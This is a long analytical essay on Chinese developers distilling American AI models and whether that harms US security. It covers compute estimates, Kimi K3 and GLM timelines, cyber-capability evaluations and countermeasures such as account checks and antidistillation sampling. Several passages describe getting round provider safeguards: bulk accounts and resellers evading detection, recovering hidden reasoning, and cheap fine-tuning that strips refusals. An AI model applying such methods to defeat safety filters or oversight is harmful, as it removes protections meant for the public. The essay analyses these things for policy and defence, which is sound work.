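Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs several-fold. The R1 experiments implied a saving of several times on one benchmark and more than a hundred times on another, so Epoch also looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. But mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch doubts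 that distillation can cancel a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. If it saved a factor of three, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power would in effect have about a third of it.

### Thirty-nine billion tokens

The size of the campaigns gives another rough check. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax in February but did not publish their length. Assuming 3,000 tokens each,

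13,000,000 × 3,000 = 39,000,000,000

or 39 billion tokens. In Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave him 150 to 400 billion for MiniMax and Moonshot together. Whether that is a lot depends on the stage of training.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| MiniMax's exchanges at 3,000 tokens each | 39 billion |
| MiniMax's exchanges at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each | 130 to 325 billion |
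| R1 examples used to train the Qwen students | about 4 billion |
| Olmo 3's SFT data | about 20 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data | 14.8 trillion |

On the lower assumption, MiniMax's exchanges are about 0.25% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training data, which is too little to give a model general knowledge of the world. But they are nearly twice Olmo 3's SFT data and about ten times what DeepSeek used for its student models. According to Lambert, SFT sets have tended to contain about a million prompts. MiniMax could have discarded 90% of its exchanges and still had 1.3 million.

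These totals probably overstate the amount of distinct text. When a model works through a long coding task, each request usually includes the conversation so far, so adding up the exchanges counts the same words many times. But Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service.

Lambert thought the exchanges MiniMax and Moonshot collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, while DeepSeek's 150,000 were too few to matter. His assessment of DeepSeek was fair in February but is now out of date, because DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, by Anthropic's later count. The s1 experiment also suggests that volume, whether high or low, is an unreliable measure of how much a model gains, since a thousand well-chosen examples nearly doubled a score.

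### Which teachers came in time

A teacher model can only have contributed to another model if it existed while that model was still being trained. R1 is the important case because it convinced many people that China had caught up. The advisory lists twelve American models as teachers for R1 and V3. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, were available before R1 came out, and none of these is a reasoning model. The list omits the obvious candidate, o1, whose hidden reasoning OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting.

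The later versions of both models fit the list better. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, by which time Claude 3.7 and previews of Gemini 2.5 were available. It released V3.1 in August, after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too late for the agencies' dates, but it could have helped to train V3.2, whose final version came out in December. Epoch AI mentions some independent evidence that DeepSeek changed which models it trained on. Comparisons of the words and phrases that models tend to use suggest that it moved from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch is unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, because it has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

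On this reading, the advisory is evidence that distillation helped DeepSeek to improve R1 after its release, but it is little evidence about the original model. The agencies also complain that DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is certainly misleading, but distilled data is only one of many things it leaves out. Mowshowitz likens it to comparing DeepSeek's spending on apples with OpenAI's spending on food.

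The dispute about Kimi K3 concerns a few weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) give the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for all users after a US export-control order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
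| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |

According to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot has argued that 37 days was too short to train a state-of-the-art model. Fable was available for only about 18 of those days because of the suspension. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, concluded that Moonshot could not have collected the data, trained K3 and released it in the two weeks from 1 July, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). His count leaves out the three days in June when Fable was also available.

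Hancock and Moonshot are clearly right about the model as a whole, because K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, months before Fable appeared. But a developer can add data near the end of training. At the rate DeepSeek was querying Claude in July, collecting a million answers takes a little over a day, and fine-tuning on them takes days. The RL that normally follows takes longer. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable for some late fine-tuning, which would be consistent with the advisory's phrase "significant Claude Fable 5 data". Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly played a part, and that much of it was probably from Fable, but that it is far from a full explanation of K3's capabilities. On the dates alone, Lambert's position looks stronger.

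K3 could still have gained a good deal from copying older Claude models. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by February Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of copying Claude through 3.4 million exchanges, and Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3. Showing that Fable came out too late to be copied for K3 would therefore clear Moonshot of only the most publicised charge.

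Much of K3's quality comes from its size. It was the largest open-weight model at its release, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters. Moonshot says changes to design and training data also made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes that distillation made a relatively small contribution at most.

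Mowshowitz judges K3's post-training, where one would expect a teacher model's influence, to be closer to the frontier than its pre-training, and he credits distillation for some of this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher he cites, puts the pre-training about eight months behind. But a company that was good at reinforcement learning would show the same pattern. Early testers also found K3 surprisingly poor at finding software flaws, given how well it programs. One tester wondered whether Claude's safeguards had kept those skills out of the training data, then said it was more likely that open models still reasoned less well.

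Lambert has a more direct argument against a large effect. Anyone can download GLM or K3 and distil from it. He said on a podcast, quoted by SiliconANGLE, that if SFT on a stronger model's answers were enough, everyone could easily catch up to those two, and they have not. K3 had been out for about a week, so for that model this was a prediction. The argument shows that distillation is not sufficient, but not whether it saves several months for a company that already has the chips, engineers and RL systems.

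### GLM-5.5 runs late

OpenAI and Anthropic got better at preventing distillation in autumn 2026, which created something like a natural experiment. If copying mattered a great deal, Chinese developers should have slowed down.

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, two people told Reuters. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot also said that safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions had become attractive substitutes, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

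This is the best evidence so far that losing access to a teacher model sets a company back. People inside or close to these companies have little obvious reason to tell Reuters that the companies depended on American models. Still, the evidence comes from only one anonymous person per company, and "partly" implies that Zhipu's delay had other causes, which are not named.

Chips are the most likely of those causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Zhipu built its stopgap, GLM-5.4. A model that much larger generally needs far more computing power to train, and could have run late even with unlimited access to Claude. The new American rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the month of the planned release. Zhipu had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push GLM-5.5 into the first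 quarter of 2027 or later, The Business Times' source said. Any delay beyond December will therefore reflect both restrictions, and nobody will be able to tell from the release date how much each contributed.

The evidence from Moonshot is no easier to interpret. The company rents computing power abroad and expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Nobody has estimated that losing Claude and GPT would delay it as much. Moonshot also switched to Google's and Meta's models, so it has never been without an American model to copy from, and the slowdown so far reflects only the effect of switching.

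Events so far fit Xu's "temporary setback" reasonably well. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the company got around at least some of its difficulties within weeks. But a few weeks is too short to tell a temporary setback from the start of a longer decline.

### How to measure the effect

An experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train three copies of one large base model, each with the same computing budget. The first copy would get SFT on answers from the best closed American model, the second on answers from the best open-weight model, and the third on examples from people and its own successful attempts. The developer would then put all three through the same RL and test them on problems that none of the teachers or students had seen.

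The difference between the first copy and the third is the value of having a strong teacher, while the difference between the first and the second is the value of access to closed American models, which the United States could hope to deny. Most published experiments compare a distilled student with an untaught one and stop before RL, so they are likely to overstate what a Chinese developer would lose if it had to switch to an open-weight teacher.

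To turn the result into months, the developer would find the factor m by which the second copy's computing budget must grow before it matches the first. If progress at the frontier is equivalent to multiplying computing power by g each year, the advantage in months is

12 × log m / log g

Suppose g is 10. If m is 3, roughly the saving Epoch has in mind for distillation in general, access to closed models is worth almost six months, as much as the whole gap Mowshowitz estimates for K3. If m is 1.2, it is worth about one month. Both values of m are compatible with the evidence published so far, but they would justify very different policies.

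An American open developer such as the Allen Institute could run a small version of this, ideally with the closed companies' permission. Only the Chinese developers know which examples they used for the models in dispute. Outsiders could instead track release dates and test scores before and after the defences improved, both for companies that relied heavily on Claude and GPT and for companies that did not, and record each company's computing power. They could then compare Zhipu's delay with what happened at other companies.

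## The argument that copying harms national security

An advantage of one month or six months matters to national security only if somebody can use it to do harm. Foreign imitators also cost American toy and furniture makers a good deal of money, but the US government does not treat those losses as a national-security issue. Before a government treats copied AI capabilities differently, it should be able to answer yes to four questions.

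1. Does the ability matter to defence, intelligence or the protection of essential services?
2. Will it reach a user who is hostile, or whom nobody can control?
3. Does copying make a real difference to when that user gets it?
4. Does that user lack an equally good source elsewhere?

Copying does not harm national security if the ability gained is irrelevant to defence, such as writing better advertisements. Nor does it if a Chinese hacking unit could have got the same ability by downloading an American open-weight model, because stopping the copying would leave the unit no worse off. Copying may wrong OpenAI and Anthropic without endangering anyone, so its unfairness does not make it a national-security harm.

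Officials and analysts give four reasons for thinking that copying puts people in danger: the Chinese military gets better AI, copied models circulate without the originals' safeguards, American chip controls become less effective, and American developers earn less, so they have less to spend on staying ahead. Official statements tend not to distinguish between these reasons, although each one alone would call for a quite different policy.

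### The White House memo and Helen Toner's testimony

The White House made its case in National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) of 23 April 2026. Kratsios accused foreign entities of "exploiting American expertise and innovation" (quoted in PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). But he conceded that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One). According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), copiers get comparable results on selected benchmarks at a lower cost. Kratsios added that copiers can deliberately strip out security protocols (quoted in Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

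The concession weakens the security argument more than the commercial one. A company that sells AI has good reason to fear a rival that costs less and looks as good on the usual tests. Military and intelligence leaders care about the hardest things a model can do, and the copy may be unable to do them. Taken alone, NSTM-4 therefore makes a stronger case that copying harms trade than that it harms defence, except where it mentions the missing safeguards.

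The memo imposed no penalties. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it committed the administration to telling American companies who is distilling their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

The day before the memo came out, Helen Toner gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a more cautious assessment (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She accepted that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation and that it helped Chinese developers, but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also pointed out that nobody can steal a whole model through distillation.

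Much of her testimony was about other leaks. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 prosecutors won the first AI-related conviction under the Economic Espionage Act, against Linwei Ding, who had taken confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Stealing a model's weights would be worse than any of these.

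Toner concluded that a policy aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good, for example if a company moved its investigators from looking for Chinese cyberattacks to looking for Chinese distillation. This is a good argument against such a policy, but it doesn't settle whether distillation is a threat. It is also relevant to whether a hostile user has another source. A Chinese developer that can get Mercor's data or a rival's training recipe needs Claude's answers less.

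### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, so outsiders can see much of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Units asked for software to find American ships and submarines, to predict social unrest from news and social media, and to make and detect deepfakes. One unit wanted to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

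These requests clearly show that the PLA is interested in AI, but they are much weaker evidence that it gains from copying. CSET counted anything that supports AI or autonomy, including facial recognition, data collection and driverless vehicles. Learning to write code from Claude would not enable a model to detect submarines. The requests CSET counted also end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Most were for small sums, probably for trials, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the resulting systems worked or entered service.

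*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026 by two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, describes several later requests that name DeepSeek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted one to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third request concerned "psychological attack" and propaganda. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province sought a practice range for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". CNAS also reports that Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

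In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools over six months, a small number for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, but its own review of notices and patents found related activity (Taipei Times, 2025). A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations (The Jerusalem Post).

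Some PLA specialists are unconvinced. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese papers that call R1 too large for small drones and report that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau describe adoption as at an early stage.

The PLA, then, is a hostile user, and it is trying out models from companies that Washington accuses of copying. But the argument also requires that copying gave the PLA something it could not easily have had otherwise, and this is harder to show. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, judges it very likely that the PLA also uses models from Meta and OpenAI. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for work with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. If so, it was an American model that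 Meta had published and DeepSeek had improved.

One reply is that an army does not regard all models as interchangeable. Chinese officers value a model that they can run on Chinese chips and that does not depend on a foreign company, and PLA writers praise DeepSeek for those reasons. To them, an improvement in DeepSeek is worth more than an equal improvement in Llama. They may also be able to use it soon, since many of the requests in CSET's study required delivery within three to six months. A head start of a few months matters much more to an army that adopts technology that quickly than to one that takes five years.

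#### From a few laboratories to the rest

Only a handful of Chinese companies have been accused of large-scale distillation, so the military argument also depends on their gains spreading. Just Security calls this spread a "distillation cascade". It cites the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a Taiwanese think tank, which argues that other Chinese developers pick up the extracted abilities from published designs and open weights. The last step would be the transfer of these abilities to the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA draws on civilian companies for AI.

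Open weights spread whatever a model has learned, and a PLA contractor can download Kimi K3 without knowing where its training data came from. But a new architecture that DeepSeek invented and published was not copied from Claude, and it would continue to spread if all copying stopped. Just Security also acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company, so nobody can say how much of the capability that reaches the PLA came from American models.

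The PLA's researchers can also distil models themselves. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers. In one, members of a unit that may belong to the PLA Rocket Force used GPT-3.5's answers to train small models to summarise computer code. In another, researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used an early OpenAI model to generate eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

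These are modest projects, though Cheung notes that such papers appear a year or two after the work, so they give only a lower bound. Some of the other papers only loosely support the charge. Cheung cites one as an attempt to hide distillation from detectors, but judging by its title, it is about planting a backdoor in federated learning, in which many computers train a model together. Cheung concludes that distillation of Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

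The military argument is most persuasive for hacking. A new radar or drone takes years of engineering in which the language model is a minor part, whereas a hacking team can use a better model the day it comes out. But the team may be able to use the original model directly instead of a copy. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude itself against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see those attacks and ban the accounts, which it cannot do when someone runs an open-weight model privately.

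### Whether refusals carry over

The provider of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The provider also filters and monitors the model's use, and can ban users. Distillation cannot copy the filters, monitoring or bans, because they stay on the provider's servers. It can copy refusals, since a student model trained on enough of them will learn to refuse. But a distiller who wants coding ability sends few prompts that provoke refusals, and discards the refusals it gets because they don't solve coding problems.

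Training on harmless answers can also weaken the refusals that a student model already had. Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). One of their harmless datasets was Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, so that experiment was a small case of distillation. When they deliberately tried to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed only ten examples and less than twenty cents. These findings support the warning in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* that a distilled model can have strong abilities and weak restraints.

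There is little reason to expect that a Chinese open-weight model built without any copying would be safer. Its developer would still decide how much refusal training to give it, and anyone who downloaded it could remove the refusals. Kratsios writes of copiers stripping away security protocols, but this happens to open models generally, including those whose developers never prompted Claude.

GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, is an example. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rated it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop exploits (programs that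 take advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models CAISI had tested, but much more often than American ones.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two results for GLM are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, included no stated criminal purpose.

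CAISI's tests measured what a user could get by prompting a model without removing its refusals. According to Semafor, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but suggested testing all powerful models, open or closed. Such testing would address the problem better than a rule about where training data came from.

Copying can still make this danger worse by making the open model more capable, or capable sooner. The harm depends on which abilities the student model picks up. There are some measurements of this for hacking.

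### Kimi K3 and the Chrome exploits

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used two tests to assess Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of them, ExploitBench, consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program. The final step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

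The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
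| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The testers had switched off the filters around the American models, so an ordinary customer could not have got these results from them. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either test.

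This gives sceptics considerable support. K3 looked close to the frontier on general benchmarks but was far behind on the ability that most worries security officials, as Kratsios's concession in April suggested it would be. The Decoder's explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a developer that distils Claude gets plenty of good code but few good exploits. On this view, the filters stop criminals from using Claude to break into networks and also stop student models from learning how.

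The explanation is attractive, but nobody has tested it, and weaker reasoning could also explain the scores. If Anthropic's account of Zhipu's hacking exercises is right, the filters also have gaps.

The same results can worry people who defend computer networks. K3's score was not so far below those of the models that American companies were selling a few weeks earlier. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 at 40.7 per cent. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent in that report and 24 per cent in the later one, so a difference of a few points means little. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gets it inside.

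One success in ten is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The attempts may not cost much. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put a full-length run of the network test at about $85 on Claude Opus, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Failed attempts might set off alarms on a real network, but the simulation has no alarms or defenders, and its designers included a route for the attacker to find. It is more like a neglected server in a small hospital than a bank's network.

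Moonshot itself seems to have decided that its models were becoming too good at this. It removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

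Leaving dangerous material out of training protects better than training a model to refuse, because somebody who downloads the model has to teach it the missing skill rather than just remove the refusal. But leaving material out lowered the score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 points, and the model still gained 48. Much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming, and no developer will remove that. The 81 per cent comes from a different test from ExploitBench, so it does not show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with the American models in the table.

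### What a few months are worth to defenders

UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. In the simulated network, it matched Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it rests on fewer tests.

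The institute calls this gap "preparation time". During it, defenders can use a powerful closed model to find flaws in their own systems while the provider's filters hinder attackers. The gap ends when an open-weight model with the same abilities and no filters becomes available.

Suppose a closed model that is very good at finding flaws comes out in month 0, and defenders start work with it at once. They find the flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them. If the number of systems still exposed halves every h months, the share left when the open model arrives after L months is

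2^(−L/h)

The next table shows this share for quick defenders, who halve their exposure every two months, and slow defenders, who take six months to do so. Both rates are illustrative.

| Open model arrives in | Still exposed, quick defenders | Still exposed, slow defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Month 4 (short end of the 2026 gap) | 25% | 63% |
| Month 7 (long end of the 2026 gap) | 9% | 45% |
| Month 10 (long end of the 2025 gap) | 3% | 31% |

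If the lead shrinks from seven months to four, quick defenders will have nearly three times as many exposed systems on the day attackers get the model. Slow defenders will be vulnerable with either lead, and some will never install the patch, so no realistic lead is long enough to protect them.

Copying is responsible only for the months it takes off the lead. If it brings the open model forward by d months, it multiplies the number of exposed systems by 2^(d/h), where h is the number of months defenders take to halve that number. With quick defenders (h = 2), a saving of one month raises the number by 41 per cent, and a saving of six months makes it eight times as large. With slow defenders (h = 6), one month raises it by 12 per cent, and six months doubles it. Current evidence on distillation is compatible with a saving of either one month or six.

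Publishing a patch also creates a risk, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. ExploitBench tests this by giving the model the vulnerable software together with the fix. The best American models used about half of the patches to take full control of the machine, and K3 did so with none. Publishing a patch will be much riskier once open models improve beyond K3's level.

This formula for lead time assumes that defenders get the closed model first and that attackers cannot use it. Neither is always true. Some attackers, for example, get past the filters. Defenders also use open models. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI's models tried to hack into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, the site fended them off partly with open-weight models. Releasing those models earlier would help such defenders too, and the formula omits that benefit.

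Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had measured. If open models trail by four to seven months, as UK AISI estimates, they would match these two models between August and November. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat a jump of that size. If they do so mainly by distillation, providers' filters on answers about hacking matter more to defenders than almost any other measure against copying.

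### What copying does to chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. Distillation makes up for some of that shortage, and CNAS adds that it frees Chinese developers' own chips for other work.

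If distilling closed American models makes each Chinese chip worth m chips in training, China's 14 becomes 14 × m. For the two values of m considered earlier, 1.2 and 3, this gives about 17 and 42, and 42 is more than half the American total. The calculation is crude, because no country trains models with all its chips, but it shows that the argument depends almost entirely on m, which nobody has measured well.

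Copying cannot replace chips, because it only multiplies what a developer can do with the chips it has. A threefold gain doesn't help a developer with no chips, since it needs them to train on the answers it collects. It needs more chips to run the finished model for millions of customers, or for an army, and copied answers do little to reduce that need. CNAS, which takes the threat from distillation very seriously, wants to keep the chip controls for this reason.

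Copying narrows the gap that the controls have opened, but it also increases the effect of withholding each further chip. If m is 3, withholding a thousand chips from a Chinese developer that distils slows its training as much as withholding three thousand from one that does not. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* makes a related criticism of NSTM-4, arguing that the White House should add measures on the connection between distillation and access to chips.

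The US government has weakened this part of the case. In January 2026 the administration moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to commercial buyers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. If it regards the computing gap as vital to security, it cannot easily explain why it would consider narrowing that gap. The restrictions on overseas data centres that took effect in November are more consistent with its complaints about copying.

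The chip argument also depends on how the saved computing power is used. A Chinese company that saves chips by distilling and uses them to run a shopping assistant has hurt nobody. The harm would again have to come from military use or from dangerous open models.

### Returns to investment

American developers spend billions on training and hope to earn the money back from subscriptions and API fees. If a rival distils their models and gives away the weights of the copy, customers have less reason to pay. Just Security argues that Chinese developers are in effect subsidising the world's AI at their American competitors' expense, and that this erodes the economic basis of American leadership.

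Cheap Chinese models have certainly spread. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a working paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose use helps developers improve the models. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. The paper's subject is China's industrial dominance.

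Lost revenue does not meet the test for a security matter without much more argument, because it involves no particular ability and no particular hostile user. Any competitor that cuts prices lowers the return on other companies' investments, and so do American companies that publish open weights. If lost revenue were enough, steel, cars and solar panels would all be security matters, and politicians have claimed that each of them is.

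The better version of the argument is that American military and intelligence agencies rely on a few private companies for the best AI, and if those companies could not pay for the next generation of models, the government would lose something it could not buy elsewhere. Governments have supported shipyards for similar reasons. This claim can be checked because it concerns the finances of particular companies. Evidence for it would be an American developer that cut back its training because copied models had taken its customers. The loss would have to come from the copying itself, not from a competitor's cheap electricity, good engineering or willingness to lose money.

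The charge of hypocrisy is also strongest when a company asks the state to protect the income it earns from its model's answers. American developers trained their own models on text and pictures from the internet, often without asking the people who made them, as Just Security acknowledges. The charge doesn't address the fear that a hostile hacking unit will get a better model, because the danger would be the same however the original model was trained.

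Protecting a valuable industry can be sensible policy, and a government may reasonably want its own companies to lead in AI. It should weigh the gain to those companies against the cost to the American businesses and researchers who use cheap Chinese models, as it would with a tariff. Secrecy and emergency powers are poor tools for protecting an industry. They also would not remove Luong's worry, because Alibaba could keep giving Qwen away even if it never sent Claude another prompt.

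## Whether AI companies can stop it alone

The companies whose models Chinese developers copy also run the services used for the copying, so they can monitor, slow and sometimes block it without asking anyone. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in February 2026 that "no company can solve this alone". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman sounded more confident in July. Asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he said it was "definitely a technical issue", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Both could be right if the remedy is technical but no single company has enough information to carry it out.

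### Checking customers and closing accounts

Providers can check who a customer is before selling access. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often used its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. It has not published how many distillers this stopped. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and still used about 25,000 accounts. Stricter checks would catch more distillers, though a reseller with stolen identity papers might still pass. Honest students and two-person start-ups would also have to produce documents and wait.

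Once a customer has an account, the provider can examine the customer's prompts, identity, network and behaviour over time. CNAS, which uses these categories, explains that resellers can disguise everything except the prompts, which the model needs in order to answer. Anthropic therefore runs programs that look for prompts typical of distillation and for accounts working together.

NSA, CISA and FBI add warning signs for subscriptions, because they say the Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They suggest looking for accounts whose use is out of proportion to the fee, and for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum. These signs can also flag a legitimate programmer who has just subscribed and is working to a deadline.

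Detection sometimes works. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to the campaign, so it evidently did not stop the copying early.

When AI companies detect copying, they usually close the accounts involved, and resellers expect this. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. Blocking a reseller's network addresses also works poorly, because honest businesses use the same infrastructure and the reseller can change addresses faster than the provider can update its blocklist.

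### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also leave the accounts open and give every customer less to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only summaries of their models' reasoning. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have stopped returning word probabilities, and that Anthropic no longer lets customers write the opening words of Claude's answer. These restrictions do not require the provider to identify distillers. But they also prevent honest customers from checking the original reasoning behind an answer, and researchers lose the probabilities they use to measure a model's uncertainty. Some distillers have recovered hidden reasoning anyway.

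Researchers have tried going further and altering the answers themselves, so that a student model learns less from them. One method, antidistillation sampling, uses a small stand-in for the distiller's student. For each word w that the teacher might write next, the provider estimates d_w, the harm that training on that word would do to the student. The teacher then picks words with probability proportional to

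exp(z_w / T + λ d_w)

where z_w is the teacher's own score for the word and T is the temperature, as before. With λ at zero the model answers normally. A larger λ makes it choose more words that are bad for the student, and some of them are also bad for the customer.

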